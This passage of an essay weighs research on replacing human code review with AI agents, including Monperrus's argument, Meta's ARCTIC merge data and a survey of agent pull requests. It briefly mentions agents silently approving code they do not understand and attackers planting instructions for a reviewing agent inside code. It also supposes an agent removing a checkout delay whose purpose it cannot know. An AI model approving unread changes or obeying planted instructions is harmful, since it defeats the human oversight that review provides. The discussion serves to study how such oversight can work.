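These arrangements depend on people having time to answer, and some researchers think most human review is no longer worth the time. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents can find defects, enforce style, explain code and keep a team informed more cheaply than colleagues can. It says that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and that changes often wait more than a day for a response. If agents write more code and people have to review all of it, either the queue grows or reviewers start approving changes they haven't really read.

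His paper presents no new data, but the last point is hard to dismiss because reviewers already write much less about each line. He also accepts that an agent may silently approve something it doesn't understand, that a model may overlook the same faults it tends to create, and that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. He suggests requiring several different agents to agree and training them to admit uncertainty. Requiring agreement would help with random mistakes, but much less when a change depends on a fact about the bank that none of the agents can look up.

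Meta has tried something close to his proposal. When ARCTIC finds that a change matches the engineer's intent and flags nothing for attention, the engineer can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes. Engineers reverted 0.33 percent of them, compared with 0.17 percent of ordinary changes. They call this "slightly elevated", although it is nearly double. They don't say how many changes the 0.33 percent figure covers, so the gap could be chance. Some of the extra reverts may also be due to problems that a reviewer would have caught before the merge. But the system selects changes that look safe, so their revert rate should have been lower than average.

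Comparing the change with the engineer's intent would not protect the shop. If the engineer asks for a faster checkout and the agent removes a delay, the change matches the request. It could qualify for merging without a colleague's review unless ARCTIC happened to mark the line.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that on public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, close to the rate for people's pull requests. But for 40 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5 percent for people's pull requests. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

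Agarwal and colleagues then used a language model to help analyse 3,100 articles and forum threads about review. They propose that reviewers' expertise and the way a team organises the work, rather than AI itself, determine whether review gets better or worse. This theory is drawn from opinions, and they present it as something to test. It is consistent with what Microsoft's engineers said, that shared files worried them much less when an expert had to approve each change.

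Even Monperrus would keep people involved in high-risk changes, new designs, regulated code, and changes that depend on "requirements that no agent has been given access to". The reason for the two-second wait is such a requirement. Neither side explains how anyone would recognise one in advance. An honest note could help, because an unconfirmed belief that could do serious harm if wrong is a sign that an agent's approval is not enough. It also matters which person is asked, since whoever wrote the 2017 commit might settle belief 3 in a single reply.
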